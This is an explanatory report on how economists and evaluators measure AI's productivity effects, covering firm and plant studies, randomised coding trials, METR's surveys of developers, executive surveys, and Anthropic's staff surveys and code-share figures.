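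The losses seem to reflect more than an accounting problem. According to the instrument-based estimates, AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, install more robots and employ fewer people. In plants at least 25 years old, it also displaced established management practices, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures, and the economists attribute about half of those plants' TFP loss to this. The firm in the earlier example lost recorded output because its staff were making something else, but a factory with stalled production lines has produced less, and correcting its accounts for hours spent on redesign wouldn't close the gap.

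The distinction is not clear-cut, because the J-curve model also treats adjustment costs as part of the hidden investment. Counting disruption as investment makes sense if it is necessary for a later gain, but if no gain follows, the disruption was only a loss.

Measuring one plant at a time can also miss gains elsewhere in the firm. McElheran and colleagues found that plants became more productive when other plants in the same firm used more AI. A plant that struggles with the technology may be working out how to use it for the rest of the company, so its loss needn't be a loss for the firm.

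### What the argument for delay has to predict

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring companies' opportunities from AI, offers a "definitive answer" to where the returns are: they exist but are delayed. This claim can be tested because the framework includes a timetable, with costs falling mainly in the first 12 to 18 months and value emerging over 24 to 42 months. Without one, the claim would be compatible with any result. If those months run from adoption, a firm that adopted at the start of 2023 should have had its full gain by the middle of 2026. If such firms have gained nothing by then, either the timetable is wrong or the gain isn't coming.

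A delayed effect also requires enough unrecorded investment now to explain the fall in productivity. In the worked example, a 5 per cent fall in output meant that staff were spending 5 per cent of their time on redesign, which can be checked against time records. If a firm's productivity has fallen by 5 per cent and its staff spend 1 per cent of their time on training and redesign, unrecorded investment explains about a fifth of the fall. A firm that bought a subscription and changed nothing else has made no unrecorded investment that could raise its productivity later.

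In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to the whole American economy. Annual GDP growth had been 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall of about $107 billion a year. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so explaining the entire shortfall would require hidden investment 2.7 to 4.1 times as large. They thought this was possible for 2017, given how highly investors had valued computer capital, but not for earlier years, when companies had spent far less on AI.

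If the gain is waiting for firms to reorganise, it should already be visible in those that have. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI-assisted software development is at the bottom of its J-curve, because developers have adopted the tools without the careful specification and checking that the tools need. That is testable today, since some teams wrote detailed specifications and checked their code thoroughly long before they had AI. The comparison needs four groups, because good working practices help with or without a new technology. Suppose average productivity in each group is as follows:

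| | Old working practices | Reorganised work |
|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 100 | 103 |
| With the technology | 99 | 108 |

Reorganisation is worth 3 points without the technology and 9 with it. The delay argument predicts this 6-point difference. If the technology did nothing, reorganisation would be worth about the same in both rows. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang found a similar pattern in share prices: computers were associated with a larger increase in market value at firms that also gave employees more responsibility and relied more on teams. This pattern is good evidence but not conclusive, because the best managers may be the ones who both adopt the technology and reorganise. An economist should check whether the firms that did both (bottom right) were already ahead before they had the technology.

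If the effect is delayed, gains should also grow with the years since adoption. Testing this requires following the same group of adopters, including those that later fail, and counting the failures in the average. Otherwise, closures among the weakest adopters will raise the average each year, which will look just like a delayed effect.

Share prices are currently the least convincing of these tests for AI. They can serve as a test because investors try to value gains that haven't arrived, and a technology that investors think worthless shouldn't add to a company's value. But *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that markets may be pricing in the later part of the J-curve before the economy has got through the early part. If investors have read the same argument about delay as everyone else, high share prices reflect their belief in that argument and aren't separate evidence that it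 is right.

Once the predicted date arrives, a finding of no gain counts against the prediction only if it is precise enough to rule out the predicted gain. Suppose a supporter predicted a gain of 4 per cent within three years of adoption, and a study of firms at the three-year mark estimates 0.5 per cent. The study contradicts the prediction if its margin of error is 2 points, but if the margin is 5 points, the gain could still be 4 per cent, and the economist needs more firms or better records to reach a conclusion.

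## Following a time saving from the task to the firm's output

Studies of whole firms may need years of data to find a productivity gain, but the time a worker spends on a task can change within weeks. Much of the evidence on generative AI therefore concerns tasks, especially programming, where software records nearly every step. Saving time on one task raises the firm's output only if the worker uses that time to do more work, colleagues can handle the extra work, and somebody wants the result.

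### Where a saving can disappear

Suppose a programmer saves five hours a week because AI writes some of her code. If she spends those hours waiting for other people, the firm gains nothing. If she writes more code, she submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Busy reviewers may leave it in a queue or send it back for corrections that use up some of the five hours, and any mistakes they miss will take up someone else's time later. The changes that pass review reach customers in a release, a new version of the product, and raise sales only if customers want them. The extra work may also be worth less than her earlier work, because she may already have been doing the most valuable tasks before she had AI.

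| Stage | Typical measure | Why the gain may shrink before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Minutes per task, lines of code | Idle time, checking and correcting the AI's work |
| Finished work | Merged pull requests, customer problems solved | Review queues, hidden mistakes |
| Product | Releases, new apps | Features that few people want |
| Sales | Revenue, use by customers | Rivals making the same improvement |

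In AI research, the stages might be code for an experiment, a completed experiment, a finding, and a better model or cheaper training. Faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for computing power to run the experiment.

### What a trial of access measures

If a company chooses at random which employees to offer a tool, those who are offered it and those who aren't should be alike on average, which removes the selection problem. The difference in their average output is the effect of offering the tool. Some people ignore the offer, so economists use the random offer as an instrument to estimate the average gain among those who use the tool only because they were offered it.

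A trial that gives an AI tool to only some programmers doesn't show what would happen if everyone had it. A programmer with the tool may send more pull requests to a colleague without it, who then has to spend more time reviewing and less time writing code. This widens the gap in output between them, so the trial overstates the gain to the firm. Randomising whole teams avoids this problem within teams but not between them. A short trial also ends before the firm has hired more reviewers or changed how it plans its products.

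*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it could only suggest code as a programmer typed. Microsoft and Accenture each gave a random group of developers access several months before the others, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomised the dates on which its teams got access. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26 per cent. The standard error gives a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

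The interval is wide partly because the groups differed little in their use of the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5 per cent, but in April the company gave the comparison group access too. Developers' output also varied greatly, and in most weeks a developer completed no pull requests.

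Evidence from customer support comes closer to measuring finished work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staged introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 support agents. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The dates of access weren't random, so the result depends on the assumption that, without the assistant, productivity would have followed parallel trends among agents who got it early and those who got it late. Customers don't have more problems just because agents work faster, so the firm gains only if customers wait less or it pays for fewer hours. Solving the same number of problems would take about 13 per cent fewer hours.

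Agents' results also varied around the average. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI cut response times by about 12 per cent in one of five groups of agents but raised them by about 9 per cent in another. Customers of the group that slowed down were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to contact the company again soon afterwards, so some of that group's work probably had to be done twice.

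The Copilot and customer-support results are now mainly of historical interest, because today's tools can write and test whole pull requests. Studies from 2026 cover some of these newer tools and follow the work further toward the firm's output.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

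That rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. used difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use stayed the same. In their preferred estimate, AI raised a developer's pull requests to 1.46 times the earlier level, given how much developers had used it by April 2026.

Even 1.46 is uncertain. Most of it comes from a link between a developer's output and the amount of AI-written code they had already accumulated, but people who submit more pull requests for any reason also accumulate more of that code. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average effects of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual level. These averages include very recent adopters. He and colleagues also argue that the two methods wrongly attribute much of the steep rise in early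 2026 to calendar time.

The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. If a developer changed how she worked in the same month that she adopted AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of that change. The company was also an unusually favourable place to test AI, because it set no limits on use and had many new code repositories. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated effect was 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones.

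A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but AI tends to write longer code for the same job, so this only partly rules out splitting. The timing is stronger evidence against it, because the number of pull requests began rising when each developer adopted AI, not when the company announced the target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

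The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review filled much of the gap. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but slower damage to the code could have gone unnoticed.

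Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is probably still small compared with the developer's pay. But a calculation of total factor productivity would have to count this spending as an input, and the company's target did not. The study also does not measure what the extra pull requests were worth to customers.

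### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers who used GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, as far as releases and app stores. Many people use AI without leaving a public trace, so a developer who seems not to use it may be a poor comparison. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year one year earlier.

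The table gives their estimates of the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, smaller than a typical pull request. Supervised agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task alone.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 36 | 11 | 10 |
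| Supervised agents | 741 | 109 | 65 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 34 | 72 | Not reported |

Adding up the columns gives the study's headline result, that commits rose by about 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the figure for commits includes autonomous agents. Excluding them, commits rose by about 145 per cent, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

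The main weakness is the comparison with the previous year. Anything else that made developers more active from one year to the next would look like an effect of AI. Developers may also take up new tools just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found that its adopters made 23 per cent more commits. Docker may have helped them, but even if the whole 23 per cent were bias, it would explain only a small part of the rise with supervised agents.

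These figures also average each developer's own percentage change, so they can differ from the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent and the most active quarter 62 per cent, so total commits probably rose by much less than the headline figure.

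The release figures cover only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting AI, and the study counts a release with one new feature the same as a release with ten. A team that releases a new version every Friday could double its work without changing its number of releases. Some of the gap between commits and releases may therefore come from how the study counts releases, but the gap is probably too wide for this to explain all of it.

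App stores give some evidence about what happens after software is released. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose, and the number of new apps on Google's store recovered slightly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases, measured by downloads or ratings over their first three months, did not rise in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

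This comparison has no control group, since every app store was exposed to AI. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if the apps got better. The figures leave out software that companies use internally and improvements to existing apps, which may be where professional developers spend most of their time. They are good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps, but weaker evidence about AI's value to established software firms.

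Gains from AI agents grew over time in both studies, but the researchers interpret this differently. He and colleagues emphasise developers' accumulated use, though they could not separate the effects of new models from other changes over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gain levelled off, then rose sharply after the release of a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model hardly changed during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests that better AI explains at least part of the growth, so an evaluator shouldn't treat all of it as a delayed effect of the original tool.

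### The limit on a partial speed-up

Even with no queues or mistakes, speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a project, 30 on coding and 70 on planning, review, testing and other work. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes 6 hours and the project takes 76. The team can complete 100 / 76 = 1.32 times as many projects in the same time. If coding became instant, the project would still take 70 hours, and the team could complete only 1.43 times as many.

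The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the original time becomes k times faster, the new time is (1 − p) + p/k of the old, and so

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

As k grows, p/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p).

The share p has to be coding's share of the team's time before it had AI. Afterwards, coding takes 6 hours out of 76, or about 8 per cent, and putting that figure into the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.07.

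The formula can also account for extra checking. If AI-written code adds 10 hours of review to each project, the total is 86 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.32 to 1.16. If it adds 24 hours, there is no speed-up. If AI instead made the other 70 hours of work 1.5 times faster and did nothing for coding, the speed-up would be 1.30, nearly as much as from making coding five times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the hours saved on coding can go into the other work. If a separate team does the reviewing and is already fully occupied, faster coding only lengthens that team's queue, and the firm completes no more projects. Real firms usually fall between these two cases.

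Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort. The elasticity of substitution determines how far extra code can make up for scarce human effort. At a value of 0.5, their formula for one stage is the same as Amdahl's law, with the weight on the previous stage's output in place of p. The value that best fitted the autocomplete results was 0.25. With a weight of 0.75, even unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by only about 59 per cent, whereas Amdahl's law would allow it to quadruple. The estimate rests on only six measured effects and a deliberately simple model, so it suggests that human work was a serious bottleneck but is not a precise measurement.

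### When cheaper tasks change what people do

Amdahl's law also assumes that the team keeps doing the same kind of project, but AI changes which projects are worth doing. Suppose the team could instead take on code-heavy projects, which also took 100 hours each before AI, but with 90 of those hours spent on coding. With coding five times faster, each one would take 28 hours.

| | Ordinary project | Code-heavy project |
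|---|---|---|
| Hours before AI | 100 | 100 |
| Hours with AI | 76 | 28 |
| Value of one project | 100 | 80 |
| Value produced in 100 hours before AI | 100 | 80 |
| Value produced in 100 hours with AI | 132 | 286 |

Before AI, the team sensibly did only ordinary projects. With AI, it does better to switch, and then produces 2.86 times as much value as before, twice the limit of 1.43 that Amdahl's law gave for instant coding.

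But if a code-heavy project is worth only 20, a team that switched would produce a value of 71 in 100 hours, less than it did without AI. It would still complete 3.57 times as many projects, so a manager who counted projects would see a large gain. The team might switch anyway if its target were a number of projects, or if code-heavy work were more enjoyable.

There is some evidence that the mix of work is changing. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and suggest that programmers who use it move more readily into new areas of software. Yet they estimate that this use raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic and other AI developers often report, is therefore a poor guide to how much more work gets done. At the company that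 He and colleagues studied, adoption had its largest proportional effect on managers, whose pull requests rose by 86 per cent. That could be a gain for the company if the managers had spare time, or a loss if they neglected their teams.

A change in the mix of work also makes time savings harder to interpret. In the example, the AI-assisted team finishes 3.57 code-heavy projects in 100 hours. The same work would have taken 357 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3.57 whether each project is worth 80 or 20. If the team always chooses the most valuable work, and an extra project is worth as much as the first, the true gain in value is between 1.32, the speed-up on its old work, and 3.57, the speed-up on its new work. Asking staff how long this week's work would have taken without AI therefore gives the top of that range, even if every answer is accurate.

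## Checking what managers and staff say about their own productivity

Asking the people who use AI is the quickest way to find out how much it helps. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that software doesn't record. But uplift is output with AI divided by what the same people would have produced without it in the same time. A programmer who says that AI doubles her output can count what she produced, but she has to guess what she would have produced without AI. The guess gets harder the longer she has used it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) quotes an employee who had last written code about five months earlier.

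An employee's estimate of her own productivity can be wrong. If AI makes a task less tiring, she may remember the task as shorter than it was. While the tool is new, a bug it fixed over lunch is also easier to remember than the afternoons when it made no difference.

She may also count work that she would never have done by hand, like the code-heavy projects in the earlier example. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company did not save four years of an engineer's time.

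A survey's average can be too high even if every answer is accurate, because enthusiasts are more likely to respond. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 programmers are enthusiasts with an uplift of 3, and the other 80 have an uplift of 1.2. The true average is 1.56, but if half of the enthusiasts and a tenth of the others respond, the survey average is 2.2.

Self-reports can understate a gain as well as exaggerate it. A manager who rarely sees the work may miss a real improvement, and staff who fear for their jobs may play one down.

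### A trial that compared belief with recorded time

To find out how far off such guesses are, researchers need both the guess and the true effect for the same people. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, collected both in a randomised trial (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

The trial involved 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average they had worked on their project for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour to do real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs, which they chose themselves. Before starting, each developer forecast how long every task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers had defined each task before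 the toss, they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer than the others. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Economics experts who saw a description of the trial had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent.

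The developers also recorded the actual times themselves, noting how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues had screen recordings for many of the tasks and could check some of these times against them. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. So they could say roughly how long their work took, but they misjudged how much difference AI made.

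The screen recordings may help explain why. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might be why it seemed faster.

The slowdown finding is now dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025, and worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not hold for unfamiliar code, small new projects or better models. The gap between what the developers believed about their speed and their recorded times is of more lasting interest, although both findings come from only 16 people.

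### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results alongside those of the first trial, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Developers | AI tools used | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
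| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

At face value, the later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the trial needed developers who were willing to do half of their tasks without AI, and more developers now refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

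Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10 per cent, and two 20-hour tasks that it shortens to two hours each. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 with it, a saving of 67 per cent. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10 per cent. But she might never have done the long tasks without AI, in which case 67 per cent overstates AI's value to her.

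Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If those were the longest tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running and struggled to say how long each task took.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals, so they don't clearly show that AI is useful. METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers more in 2026 than it did in early 2025, but it bases this on conversations with participants, and participants in the first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

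METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR (2026) also tried to improve the questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. Their median estimate of how much AI had sped up their tasks was 3 times, while their median estimate of how much more valuable it had made their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

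One version of the value question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce last month's value. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI. The two answers should be roughly reciprocals, because someone who would have needed two months would have produced about half the value in one, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. A third version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

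METR expected gains in speed to exceed gains in value, because people use AI for low-value jobs that it does quickly. In its example, an academic spends 10 per cent of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic appears to work 3.9 times as fast overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website adds almost nothing to their research.

Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial expected at about that time. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, which is a speed-up of 1.32 times, but the trial recorded a slowdown. The two groups did different work, but the match suggests that surveys can agree with one another and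 still be wrong.

Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and contacts. People who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and had adjusted their answers. They may have adjusted too far, or their work may differ from that of the other respondents.

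METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. One of the others seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity, not ten times the value.

Researchers can also test people's answers by asking what they would give up to keep AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and employers receive much of the benefit. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents so that their answers have consequences.

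### What executives report

Executives see less of the daily work but more of the firm's results, and they report much smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, since producing 0.8 per cent more with 0.7 per cent fewer workers would raise output per worker by about 1.5 per cent. Nearly half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people.

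An executive who reports no effect probably means that she hasn't noticed one. If her firm's sales go up or down by 10 per cent in a normal year, she could easily miss a 1 per cent gain from AI. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the effect was zero, but it suggests that very large gains at the typical firm are unlikely.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 finance executives in the United States about productivity in two ways. Each executive estimated how much AI had changed output per worker. They also estimated how much it had changed the firm's revenue and its number of employees, from which the economists calculated

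implied productivity growth = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

Executives chose from ranges, such as "1 to 5 per cent", and the economists used the midpoint. If an executive chose that range for output per worker but reported no change in revenue or employment, her reported gain was 3 per cent and her implied gain was zero. The averages were:

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
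| Reported gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The gap remained when the economists used the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints. They think it probably reflects quality improvements and a delay before productivity gains raise revenue. They also note that the implied gain for 2026 equals the reported gain for 2025, which is consistent with revenue catching up a year later. But the 2026 figure is the executives' forecast, so it can't yet confirm the delay. The gap would also appear if staff saved time without producing more, or if executives overestimated the effect on productivity.

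Baslandze and colleagues call the lower figures "measured" gains in a later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026). That word is too generous, because a firm's accounts don't show how much of its revenue is due to AI. The executive has to guess that too, so the calculation compares one guess with two others. It can show that an executive's answers are inconsistent, but not which of them is right.

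The two surveys also differ more than their modest averages suggest. At least a quarter of Baslandze and colleagues' executives reported a productivity gain in 2025 alone, while only about a tenth of Yotzov and colleagues' reported any effect over three years. The first group also expected a 3.0 per cent gain in 2026, more than twice what the second group expected over three years. Different mixes of firms probably don't explain much of this, since Baslandze and colleagues got almost the same averages after weighting their sample to match American firms by size and industry. The wording of the questions, the countries covered and who chose to respond may matter more. Most of the finance executives came from a panel of about 2,500, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*, and only 603 panel members responded.

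### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

The largest reported gains come from the staff of an AI developer. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The estimate was for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the four-year repair job. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers.

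Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" because many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question, and because METR had found that developers can overestimate the benefit of AI. It still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. It gave no corrected figure, so "somewhat lower" could mean 3.5 or 2.

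It is also unclear what increased fourfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers one straightforward reading in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*: having the AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. That is a much stronger claim than that a typical researcher writes code or runs analyses four times faster, since researchers may still wait as long as before for computing power.

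In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was an earlier survey in which none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this evidence. The lowest option employees could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 per cent, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

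METR had smaller concerns about the survey's framing. The title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

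Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Contacting only one side can bias a survey even without pressure because, if some people misread the question in each direction, it corrects only the mistakes that make the model look capable. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

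METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Whether a model can replace a junior researcher is therefore a poor test of how much it speeds up research.

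The answers were less one-sided for the next model, Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that one of the 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so within three months.

### How to discount a self-report

Suppose an AI developer has 200 researchers, of whom 80 answer a survey and say that AI makes them 3 times faster on average. An evaluator could discount this figure as follows:

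1. Find out exactly what the survey asked. If it asked about speed on the work people do now, 3 is probably an upper limit on the gain in value.
2. Allow for the people who didn't answer. If the other 120 would have said 1.5 on average, the average for all 200 is 2.1. The 1.5 is an assumption, so it is worth trying other values and interviewing a few of the 120.
3. Check the largest claims against finished work, because a few very large answers can raise an average considerably.
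4. Run a small trial with the same researchers. Let chance decide which tasks they do with AI, then ask how much time they think it saved. If they think AI halved the time but it really cut it by 30 per cent, they believe in a speed-up of 2 when the true figure is 1.43. They have overestimated it by a factor of 1.4, which reduces the 2.1 to 1.5.

Even the 1.5 figure applies only to tasks like those in the trial, and it measures how fast researchers complete them, not how much the company discovers.

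An evaluator who can't run a trial can't reliably correct self-reports using the error from METR's first trial, because the result depends on how that error is expressed. Developers in that trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.49. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold gain by 1.49 gives 2.7. The same error can also be expressed as 39 percentage points of time. A fourfold gain means that work takes 75 per cent less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 36 per cent, or a speed-up of only 1.6. The trial gives no reason to prefer one calculation to the other. Its margin of error also means that the factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7.

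The size of the error probably also depends on the work and the tool. The developers in the trial used early-2025 AI on code they knew very well, and there is no evidence that researchers using a much stronger model would misjudge its effect by the same amount. METR knows of no other study that compares survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure, so nobody knows how much the error varies.

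Respondents may also have heard of the trial. If they have already lowered their answers because of it, as METR's staff may have done, dividing by 1.49 would discount those answers twice. The correction also can't account for gains that executives didn't notice when they reported no effect, because zero gain divided by any factor is still zero.

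## Reading AI developers' figures on code, agents and automated research

AI developers also publish figures from their own records, such as how much of their code AI writes and how many AI agents they run. Developers can produce these figures without estimating what would have happened had they not used AI, so none of the figures is an estimate of uplift. They measure four things: the share of work that AI does, the volume of activity, success on a fixed task, and how far AI works without human direction. An evaluator needs at least one more number to turn any of them into a productivity effect.

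### Shares of code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. This figure counts lines that went into production, while the public estimates of 90 per cent or more by Anthropic's leaders also include scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic's system for attributing code has gaps and the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote either.

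In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that over 30 per cent of the company's code used AI suggestions, but put the gain in engineering speed at about 10 per cent. Both figures are old, and most AI help at the time was autocomplete. If AI finishes a line that a programmer was about to type, the line counts towards the share, but she saves only a few seconds.

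The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much code a company produces in total. If AI writes 80 per cent of the lines and people write as many as before, the company produces five times as much code. If people write only a fifth of what they used to, the company produces the same amount, and the gain is whatever they do with the time they save.

### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same report gives the same multiple but compares the current rate with 2021–2025. The two multiples can't both be exactly eight, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose during 2025. An evaluator would need the quarterly figures to calculate the increase over either period.

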